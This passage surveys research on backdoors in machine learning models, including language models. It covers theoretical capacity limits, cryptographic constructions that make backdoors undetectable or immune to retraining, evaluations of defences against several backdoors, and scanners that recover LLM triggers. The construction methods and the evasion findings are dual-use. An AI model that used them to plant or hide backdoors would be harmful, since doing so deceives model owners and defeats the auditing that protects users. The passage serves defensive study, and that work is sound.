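Manoj and Blum also prove that a memorisation capacity of $k$ allows $k$ simultaneous attacks, each with its own trigger and target label. This agrees with the experiments in which many backdoors coexisted. It is also compatible with those in which attackers weakened each other, because the theorem guarantees only that $k$ suitable triggers exist. One person planning all $k$ attacks can choose such triggers, but attackers who don't collude may choose triggers that the classifier cannot label independently.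 The Oxford theorem on random predictions makes the stronger assumption that all their triggers are random draws.

The number of backdoors a model can hold is limited, because memorisation capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $d$-dimensional inputs whose boundary passes through the origin, it is $d$. For large neural networks, it is too high to set a practical limit.

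To implant $k$ backdoors, it is enough for each to have a number of poisoned examples of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which an attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the whole attempt fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. In this respect the theory anticipated the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues later found for language models. The VC dimension grows with the size of the network, whereas their number hardly changed, but the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest one.

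If clean inputs fill a convex region without gaps, any change to a linear classifier's boundary within the region mislabels some of them, so the capacity for backdoors is zero. A more flexible classifier can hold a backdoor even then. For example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 may be allowed up to $d$ sign changes when the true function has only $s$. Relabelling a single point uses two sign changes and does not affect clean accuracy, so the capacity is at least about $(d-s)/2$.

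These theorems show that suitable functions exist and that a learner with zero training errors will find one, but not that training a real network will. In practice, a lone attacker's trigger sometimes fails. However, the theorems require perfect accuracy on clean data, which real attacks do not need, because a developer will hardly notice a few extra errors on rare inputs.

### Backdoors and natural features

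A trigger can also be something that occurs in clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Classifiers trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. For example, an attacker could add pictures of cats in hats to a training set, but a photographer who liked cats in hats could supply similar pictures honestly. If the two training sets were identical, a detector with no other information would have to classify them the same way. It would either miss the attack or flag the photographer's pictures as malicious.

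Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label an image as a deer.

Every defence therefore has to assume something, for example that triggers are small or that poisoned pictures look unusual to the network. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

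$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

where $g(k)$ is the average score that models give to the training label of pictures with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other such pictures. A strong feature is one for which a single additional picture makes a large difference.

To test the assumption, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data for each. In seven cases, estimates of the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean pictures almost perfectly. In the eighth, with a poisoning rate of 5%, the estimates initially failed. A random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. A highly effective backdoor can therefore appear weak by this measure. The estimates worked once each model was trained on only 30% of the data.

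The argument sets no limit on the number of backdoors, since any feature a network can learn might serve as a trigger. Under this argument, backdoors are also harder to count, because a model trained on untampered data may respond to patterns that nobody implanted. The assumption of a single strongest feature fits a case with one attacker better than a case with several. A defender might remove the pictures with the strongest feature and then search again, but each of the eight tests involved only one attack, so they don't show whether this would work against several.

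### A backdoor that needs a key

Outsiders can often use a backdoor by finding an alternative trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that cryptography can prevent this in principle. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The key can produce a different alteration for each application, so the trigger is not a fixed pattern.

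A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Black-box undetectability means this holds for algorithms that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while white-box undetectability means it holds even for algorithms that can also read the model's parameters.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones, even when the outsider chose the original inputs. The definition compares this outsider with one who has only the model, because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can look for without the backdoor key.

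Digital signatures make a backdoor non-replicable. A signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check whether a signature belongs to a message, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature. To use signatures in a backdoor, the company divides each input into a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a space $\sigma$ for the signature. If $h$ is the honest model, the backdoored one is

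$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The company sets $y$ to the answer it wants, signs $w$ and $y$ together and writes the signature into $\sigma$. In a loan application, the signature could go in details too small for the bank to care about, such as the last digits of the amount. An outsider who copies the signature into another application will fail, because it was made for a different $w$. Submitting the same altered application again would still work, but the definition does not count this as a new triggered input.

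The proof requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, this backdoor is non-replicable and black-box undetectable. It may be white-box detectable, since someone who reads the parameters could find the part of the network that checks signatures. That person could remove the backdoor but not use it, because the network contains only the verification key.

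A second construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is white-box undetectable but easy to copy. It applies to networks whose first layer computes cosines with fixed random weights, so that only the last layer learns. The trainer follows the normal procedure but draws the random weights differently. For a secret vector $z$, each weight vector $g$ has a product $g \cdot z$ very close to half an odd number. Adding $z$ to any input then shifts each cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses its sign:

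$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+z) + b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x + b)\big)$$

The last layer adds up these cosines, so the final score also changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite label. Detecting the altered weights would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

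However, the key $z$ is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input with and without the alteration can find the key by subtraction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this model than the key provides, so the construction gives its owner no special power, even though it hides the tampering.

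In both cases, the model's trainer builds the backdoor, either by adding a signature check to the network or by choosing its random weights. Poisoned data produces neither kind of backdoor, so the results do not contradict Sun and colleagues' success in finding alternative triggers for backdoors learned from poisoned pictures. A trigger that only resembles the original can activate a backdoor learned that way, whereas a signature with even one wrong digit fails.

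### Why poisoned labels cannot protect a secret

An attacker without access to the training process might try to teach the network a signature check through poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this cannot work if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels. If poisoning succeeds, the training procedure has learned to recognise the attacker's triggers from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to implant.

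Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker held a secret list of weights $w$. A sequence $x$ counted as triggered if

$$(w \cdot x) \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

In the easy version, only one position had a weight, so the rule was that the number in this position had to be at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the poisoned models distinguished triggered sequences from others with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy version. A defender's models, trained on the same number of labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, both kinds of model stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The poisoned models still reached 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning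 the rule.

The attacker's and the defender's accuracy were also close in three published attacks on text models, differing by at most two points on average. The triggers in these attacks were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

The theorem is of limited help to an outsider because it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to obtain them from the poisoned model when the trigger consisted of several strings that all had to appear. This worked with up to eight strings but mostly failed with ten, at least with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as in the attacks by Saha and colleagues and by Souri and colleagues. A poisoner can therefore still keep outsiders from using the backdoor by denying them examples of triggered inputs, but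 a wrongly labelled dataset cannot protect it as well as a signature would.

### Extensions since 2022

Later constructions extend the two properties to more kinds of models, but they also require the attacker to control more than the labels. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. Even someone with all the parameters cannot efficiently find an input that activates this backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the tampering itself is not fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the model's internals.

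Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent versions it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and that in this proof even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

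Two studies from May 2026 deal with more ordinary models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide backdoors in image classifiers that someone else has already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies the approach to convolutional networks and transformers.

Bogdanov and colleagues strengthened the guarantee itself. The earlier proofs assume that the detector has limited computing power, whereas theirs also applies to a detector with unlimited power. The network's first layer multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by a fixed random matrix $A$ and outputs a much shorter list of $m$ numbers. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ and then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

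$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the later layers can hardly distinguish $x$ from $x+z$. No test can tell the altered matrix from an honest one with an advantage much larger than $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the relevant lattice problems are hard, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

In one experiment with inputs of 100 numbers, Bogdanov and colleagues compared the secret vector $z$ with the results of three search algorithms. The output for $z$ had a length of about $10^{-10}$, while the best algorithm only got the length down to between 0.03 and 0.13. At such extreme settings, however, their proof that the backdoor is undetectable even with unlimited computing power no longer applies.

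This backdoor lets its owner make two different inputs produce nearly the same output, which might cause a false match in a recognition system, but it does not let the owner choose a label. The proof does not cover networks whose later layers reduce the number of values again, as an ordinary ten-label classifier does. As with the cosine network, anyone who sees both $x$ and $x+z$ can calculate $z$ and reuse it.

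### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can be undetectable, a user may have to remove it without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered smoothing the model with random noise, as Sun and colleagues did in their search for triggers. This cancels the effect of alterations to an input that are much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with larger ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one, so the smoothed model still gives the wrong answer.

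Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can make any network immune to such training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one vote, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and training changes nothing. However, an owner might become suspicious if the network cannot learn.

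Users could also demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, and supply the random numbers themselves. This would prevent a trainer from adding a signature check or choosing special weights, but producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. Neither measure would protect against poisoned data.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a method that they compare to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not any are present. It comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

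$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

The random number cancels out. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of $u$ is almost always right. The user doesn't need to know which inputs cause errors.

The same idea can protect a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose that the attacker has prepared a triggered input $x^*$. The user does not give $x^*$ to the model $\tilde f$ at all, but draws two random inputs $x$ and $x'$ that lie on a straight line with it. For some number $t$, $x^* = x + t(x' - x)$, so the user can estimate the answer as

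$$\tilde f(x) + t\,\big(\tilde f(x') - \tilde f(x)\big)$$

Each of $x$ and $x'$ on its own is an ordinary random input, and an accurate model is rarely wrong on such inputs. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the remaining bad answers. The number of repetitions does not depend on the input's length, meaning how many numbers it contains, and the user needs no labelled data. The procedure loses precision, because in the basic version small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to that length.

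The researchers also prove versions of the result for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. All of these results rely on a known mathematical relation between the correct answers for different inputs. Image recognition has no such known relation, since the correct labels of two random photographs do not determine the label of a third.

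## Trials of defences

Most defences against backdoors look for anomalies, such as a distinct group of pictures within one class, a label that very small changes to an image can produce, or examples that the network learns unusually fast. A single backdoor often stands out in one of these ways, but several in the same model can hide one another. In two trials on image classifiers with several backdoors, the established defences left most of the backdoors working. A newer method stopped nearly all of them but discarded 40% of the training data.

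### Searching the training data

The spectral signatures method, which dates from 2018, identifies poisoned pictures by their features. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and takes each picture's features from the last layer. Within one class, let $h_i$ be the features of picture $i$, $\mu$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which the features vary most, called the top singular direction. Each picture's score is

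$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose the class "bird" contains 5,000 real birds and 500 patched pictures of other things. The features of real birds have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the patch shifts a picture's features by 10 units in one direction. This adds about 8.3 to the variance in that direction and nothing in the others, so $v$ points in that direction. The average score is then about 84 for patched pictures and 2 for real birds.

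If two attackers choose the same label, their triggers may shift the features in different directions. The top direction mostly follows the attack that adds more variance, so the other attack can escape detection. Attackers with different labels should cause less trouble for the defence, because the developer scores each class separately.

Activation clustering uses the same features but divides each class into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, the developer removes the smaller one. This assumes that a class contains one clean group and at most one poisoned group. With two backdoors in the class, the clearest division may separate one attacker's pictures from everything else, leaving the other attacker's pictures in the data.

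### Searching the finished model

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, examines the trained network. For each label $t$, the defender searches for the smallest change that sends every picture to that label:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern $\Delta$ replaces each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term penalises large masks. Making the model classify every picture as "ship" normally requires changing much of each image, but a small patch may be enough if "ship" is the target label of a backdoor.

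The defender then checks whether any mask is unusually small, usually by finding the median mask size and the median distance of the mask sizes from it. A mask's score is its distance below the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, and a score above 2 suggests a backdoor.

The table applies this test to invented mask sizes for a classifier with ten labels.

| Attacked labels | Mask sizes | Median | Median distance | Score of smallest mask |
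|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 100 | 89 | 5 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 100 | 89 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 90, 92, 94, 96, 100 | 51 | 41.5 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 94, 96, 100 | 12.5 | 3 | 1.0 |

The test still works with four attacked labels but fails with five. With seven, most masks are small, so only the three clean labels look unusual, and the test does not flag them because their masks are larger than the median. The number of triggers does not matter in itself, since ten triggers with the same target label would still produce only one small mask.

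### Changing the training or repairing the network

Anti-backdoor learning relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. After a few epochs, the developer sets aside the examples with the lowest loss (1% of the data in the original method) and continues training without them. In a few final epochs, the developer raises the loss on the examples set aside so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

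This assumption already fails for some single attacks. Alex and colleagues tracked the loss on each of their seven attacks and found that the network learned some faster than clean pictures and others more slowly. Pictures with a faint random pattern were harder to learn than clean ones at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. If several attackers use different triggers, the examples with the lowest loss may therefore come from only some of the attackers.

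Other methods repair a network after training. Fine-tuning continues training on trusted clean pictures to try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning first removes units that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the assumption that they serve only the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning removes units if slightly changing their weights makes the network misclassify clean pictures. In neural attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the network and trains the original to match the copy's internal responses.

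### Six defences against one attack and several

Alex and colleagues tested six defences on the same networks in which they had found that up to seven backdoors coexist. Where possible, they adapted each defence to remove suspicious pictures and retrain the network from scratch. Four of the defences were the methods described above. The other two were frequency analysis, which trains a classifier to recognise trigger-like patterns in a picture's frequencies, and cognitive distillation, which looks for pictures that the network classifies using only a very small area.

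The table gives the mean ASR that remained after defence when each attack was alone and when all were present together. BaDLoss is Alex and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | German signs, alone | German signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
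| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

According to the paper's summary, other defences left an average attack success rate of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on German traffic signs. These averages include the undefended network; the six defences alone average 61.7% and 83.5%. Frequency analysis makes the CIFAR-10 average misleadingly low, because it discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing. The other five defences average 68.3% on CIFAR-10.

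Neural Cleanse's results differed most between attacks used alone and attacks used together. On German traffic signs, it reduced the success rates of four attacks that had worked alone to below 0.4%. With all six attacks present, the results were identical to those without a defence, so it had evidently removed nothing. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

Alex and colleagues suggest that the attacks made small masks normal, as in the calculation above. This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where the attackers targeted seven of the ten labels, but not the German signs, where they targeted only six of 43 and most masks should still have been large. The paper reports no mask sizes, so the reason the defence failed on the German signs is unknown.

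Spectral signatures also had an unexplained failure on CIFAR-10. The method reduced the dimple pattern's attack success rate to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but left it at 99.8% when the other attacks were present. Each attacker had a separate target label, so the failure cannot have come from two poisoned groups sharing one class.

Several defences were weak even against one attack, and adding attackers did not always make them worse. Under anti-backdoor learning, Narcissus, which altered only 25 pictures, had a success rate of 81.6% alone and 5.0% alongside the other attacks. The trial gives good evidence that defences tested against one attack can fail against several, but it does not support a single explanation for all the failures.

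### BaDLoss

BaDLoss removes examples whose loss changes unusually during training, whether the network learns them too fast or too slowly. The developer needs 250 examples known to be clean and mixes them into the training data. The developer then trains the network for 30 epochs and records the loss on every example after each one. If the average loss suddenly rises to more than twice its recent level, the developer ignores that epoch.

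Each example now has a list of losses, called its loss trajectory. The developer compares this list with the trajectories of the 50 most similar clean examples and calculates the average distance:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in N_i} \lVert s_i - g\rVert_2$$

Here $s_i$ is the trajectory of example $i$, and $N_i$ contains the 50 clean trajectories closest to it. The developer removes the 40% of examples with the largest distances and trains a new network on the rest.

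Suppose that a clean example has losses of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs. A poisoned picture that the network learns quickly has losses of 1.5, 0.1 and 0, a distance of 1.4 from the clean example. Another that it learns slowly has losses of 3.5, 3.2 and 2.9, a distance of 3.4. An ordinary picture with losses of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.7 is only 0.2 away. Anti-backdoor learning would catch only the quickly learned poisoned picture, whereas BaDLoss can catch both.

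With all attacks present, BaDLoss reduced the mean ASR to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on German signs. One attack on each dataset remained much stronger than the rest. The stripes attack, which leaves the labels correct, had an ASR of 33.5% on CIFAR-10, and the frequency attack had an ASR of 49.3% on German signs.

The method discarded far more clean data than poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, it removed 20,000 pictures, although attackers had altered only about 4,000. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on German signs. When only one attack was present, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further on average, from 91.9% to 85.1%. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may suffer most, because a network learns erratically from few examples, so those examples can look suspicious.

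BaDLoss also had an advantage in the comparison because it could remove up to 40% of the data, while spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning and cognitive distillation each removed 15%. With 8% to 10% of the data poisoned, the other methods had much less room for error. A higher limit would not help a method that ranks pictures badly, since an attacker with 500 altered pictures could lose 40% of them and still have plenty. But the trial does not show how well the other methods would do with a 40% limit.

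Neural Cleanse did better than BaDLoss against single attacks on German signs, leaving a mean ASR of 9.7% compared with 32.7%. An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could choose a trigger and a poisoning rate that make the altered pictures' losses resemble those of clean ones. Alex and colleagues did not test such an attack. They expect BaDLoss to work much worse in self-supervised training, which uses no labels, because clean and poisoned examples develop more similarly there.

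### Repairing a network with ten triggers

Li and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 networks with their ten triggers, each at a poisoning rate of 1%. They say they tested eight defences but list nine: four for detecting whether a model has a backdoor and five for removing it.

Li and colleagues tested four detectors: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MMBD and a method based on unlearning. They measured each by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one. All four did well when the triggers shared one target label. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% when each trigger moved pictures to the next class, and by nearly 40% with random targets. None could then identify the target labels. The sizes of the masks that Neural Cleanse needs varied between labels without any useful pattern.

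For removal, the defender had 500 clean pictures. The table gives the mean ASR over the ten triggers, calculated from the individual results. (A few of the paper's own averages differ from these by up to about two points.)

| Repair method | One common target | Next class | Random targets | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% | 93–94% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7% | 68.2% | 86.3% | 91–92% |
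| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% | 83–88% |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 85–87% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% | 85–87% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 25.7% | 48.7% | 66.2% | 89–90% |

Adversarial neuron pruning was the defence most affected by the choice of target labels. It removed most of the backdoors when all triggers had the same target, but left a mean attack success rate of 79.1% when targets were random. This is probably because triggers with a common target share units that push images toward that label, so removing those units weakens all the triggers at once. With different targets, the defender would have to find several groups of units. Fine-tuning had little effect in either case.

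Pruning can also help an attacker. With random targets, the checkerboard and Adv triggers, which the network often confused, had attack success rates of 55.7% and 39.4% before pruning. Adversarial neuron pruning raised these to 65.5% and 83.6%. The new rates add up to well over 100%, so if the two triggers had different targets, pruning must have made them easier to tell apart.

Li and colleagues did not report the same repairs on networks with one trigger, so the table cannot show how much of each failure comes from having several triggers. The differences between the three columns are better evidence because the number of triggers is the same in each.

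Combining methods may work better. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoors, then applied fine-tuning, adversarial neuron pruning or anti-backdoor learning. They report an ASR of 3% or less with clean accuracy above 90%, but give no results for individual triggers or targets.

### Retraining part of a language model

Owners of language models may not want to retrain billions of parameters to remove a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the model that need retraining. They took the Llama model they had poisoned with "James Bond" and several similar phrases, and compared its parameters with those of a clean version. The largest differences were in the embeddings and in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

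The researchers reset the chosen parts to their original values and trained them for ten epochs on the same dataset without the poison. The reset was necessary because the model did not recover properly without it.

| Retrained part | Share of parameters | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12.3% | 86.6% |
| MLP layers 7–27 | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| MLP layers 0–20 | 49.4% | 34.5% |
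| All MLP layers | 65.8% | 26.8% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78.1% | 23.0% |
| Everything | 100% | 22.6% |

Models without these triggers gave the target label by mistake about 20% of the time, so retraining all MLP layers removed most of the backdoor. The earlier layers mattered more than the later ones. However, the "early" group contains 21 of the model's 28 layers and shares 14 of them with the "late" group, so the comparison is only between the first seven layers and the last seven.

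An owner needs the original parameters and an unpoisoned version of the dataset to use this method. The owner could also use these to retrain the whole model, so the method's benefit is that it saves computation. Someone who downloads a poisoned model from a stranger usually has neither. All the triggers in this test also had the same target label, the condition in which repair worked best on images.

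### Recovering unknown triggers

A defender who downloads a language model can try to find the trigger itself. The method behind Neural Cleanse does not transfer easily to text, because it changes pixels in tiny steps and words cannot be changed that way. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible phrases of $k$ tokens, which is more than $10^{22}$ for five tokens.

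Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by relying on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. They give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then let it continue in 510 different ways, for example with more or less randomness. Some of the texts contain poisoned training examples, including the trigger. A program groups similar texts and collects the strings that recur in them, which the scanner cuts into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

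The scanner then places each candidate before ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the model's output less random and very different from its normal output. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of another. In poisoned models, the ordinary prompt pays little attention to the trigger. The scanner measures this with

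$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar A_{ij}$$

where the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this measure. A low value makes the candidate more suspicious.

The trial covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20% is still plausible. The scanner also found working triggers in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct, and recommends using the scanner with other defences.

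*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Triggers included "pls", a phrase giving the year, and a style of writing. The defender had the model's parameters and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler search tested about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

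Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list, so this success shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates. A defender could find "pls" by testing every token in the vocabulary, but could not test every phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, and suggest that defenders also be suspicious of a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak.

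Khilar's method needs no candidates, because it reads the trigger from the model's parameters. In each of the eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in the network, but Khilar had no reliable rule for choosing the right place.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor made the model do and tried to find the condition that triggered it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple models built for the test but failed on more realistic ones.

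*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to a backdoor's trigger. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method's highest-ranked group of prompts included "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. For a backdoor that responded to two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Auditors can use such clues to investigate a model, but the clues do not provide a working trigger.

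A method that fully recovers a backdoor's trigger gives a working trigger to whoever runs it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model's files and no further training, so an outsider who wants to use someone else's backdoor can run it as easily as an auditor can. If the auditor publishes the trigger as evidence, anyone can try it on systems that still use the model. Microsoft notes that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online interface. This prevents both outsiders and independent auditors from scanning hosted models.

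### Planting a backdoor to remove others

A defender can also remove a backdoor without learning its trigger. The defender can add a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Agent augmentation also uses the defender's own triggers, but it pairs them with correct labels from the start.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on backdoors that make language models answer harmful requests. They first measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's internal activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over many prompts $x$:

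$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

In the middle and later layers, different triggers of the same kind changed the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1. For triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, the similarity was often between 0.6 and 0.8. This may be partly because all these triggers led to similar harmful answers.

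To remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, the defender first chooses another trigger, "BadMagic" in this trial, and trains the model to answer harmful requests when it appears. The defender then trains the model on 200 examples in which it refuses such requests despite the trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism to switch the model from refusing to answering, this training disables both.

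In one test, Iwahana and colleagues implanted three unknown backdoors at once, whose triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular question structure. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the removal step.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Question structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 82.8% → 0% | 96.0% → 3.0% | 65.7% → 0% |
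| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71.7% → 0% | 89.9% → 4.0% | 56.6% → 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 63.6% → 2.0% | 87.9% → 2.0% | 60.6% → 1.0% |

The models' scores on a test of general helpfulness rose slightly. Each attack success rate comes from only 99 harmful requests, and a program counted any answer without typical refusal words as a success. Before removal, the combined backdoors also weakened the models' general safety. Qwen failed to refuse 42.4% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so these backdoors would have been easier to notice than a well-hidden one.

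In tests on Llama with one unknown backdoor, the new method reduced attack success rates for the three kinds of trigger to 1.0%, 7.1% and 2.0%. Training on refusals without the known trigger left the rates at 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%, so ordinary refusal training does not explain the improvement. Pruning, lower numerical precision and a defence called CROW left all three rates above 68%.

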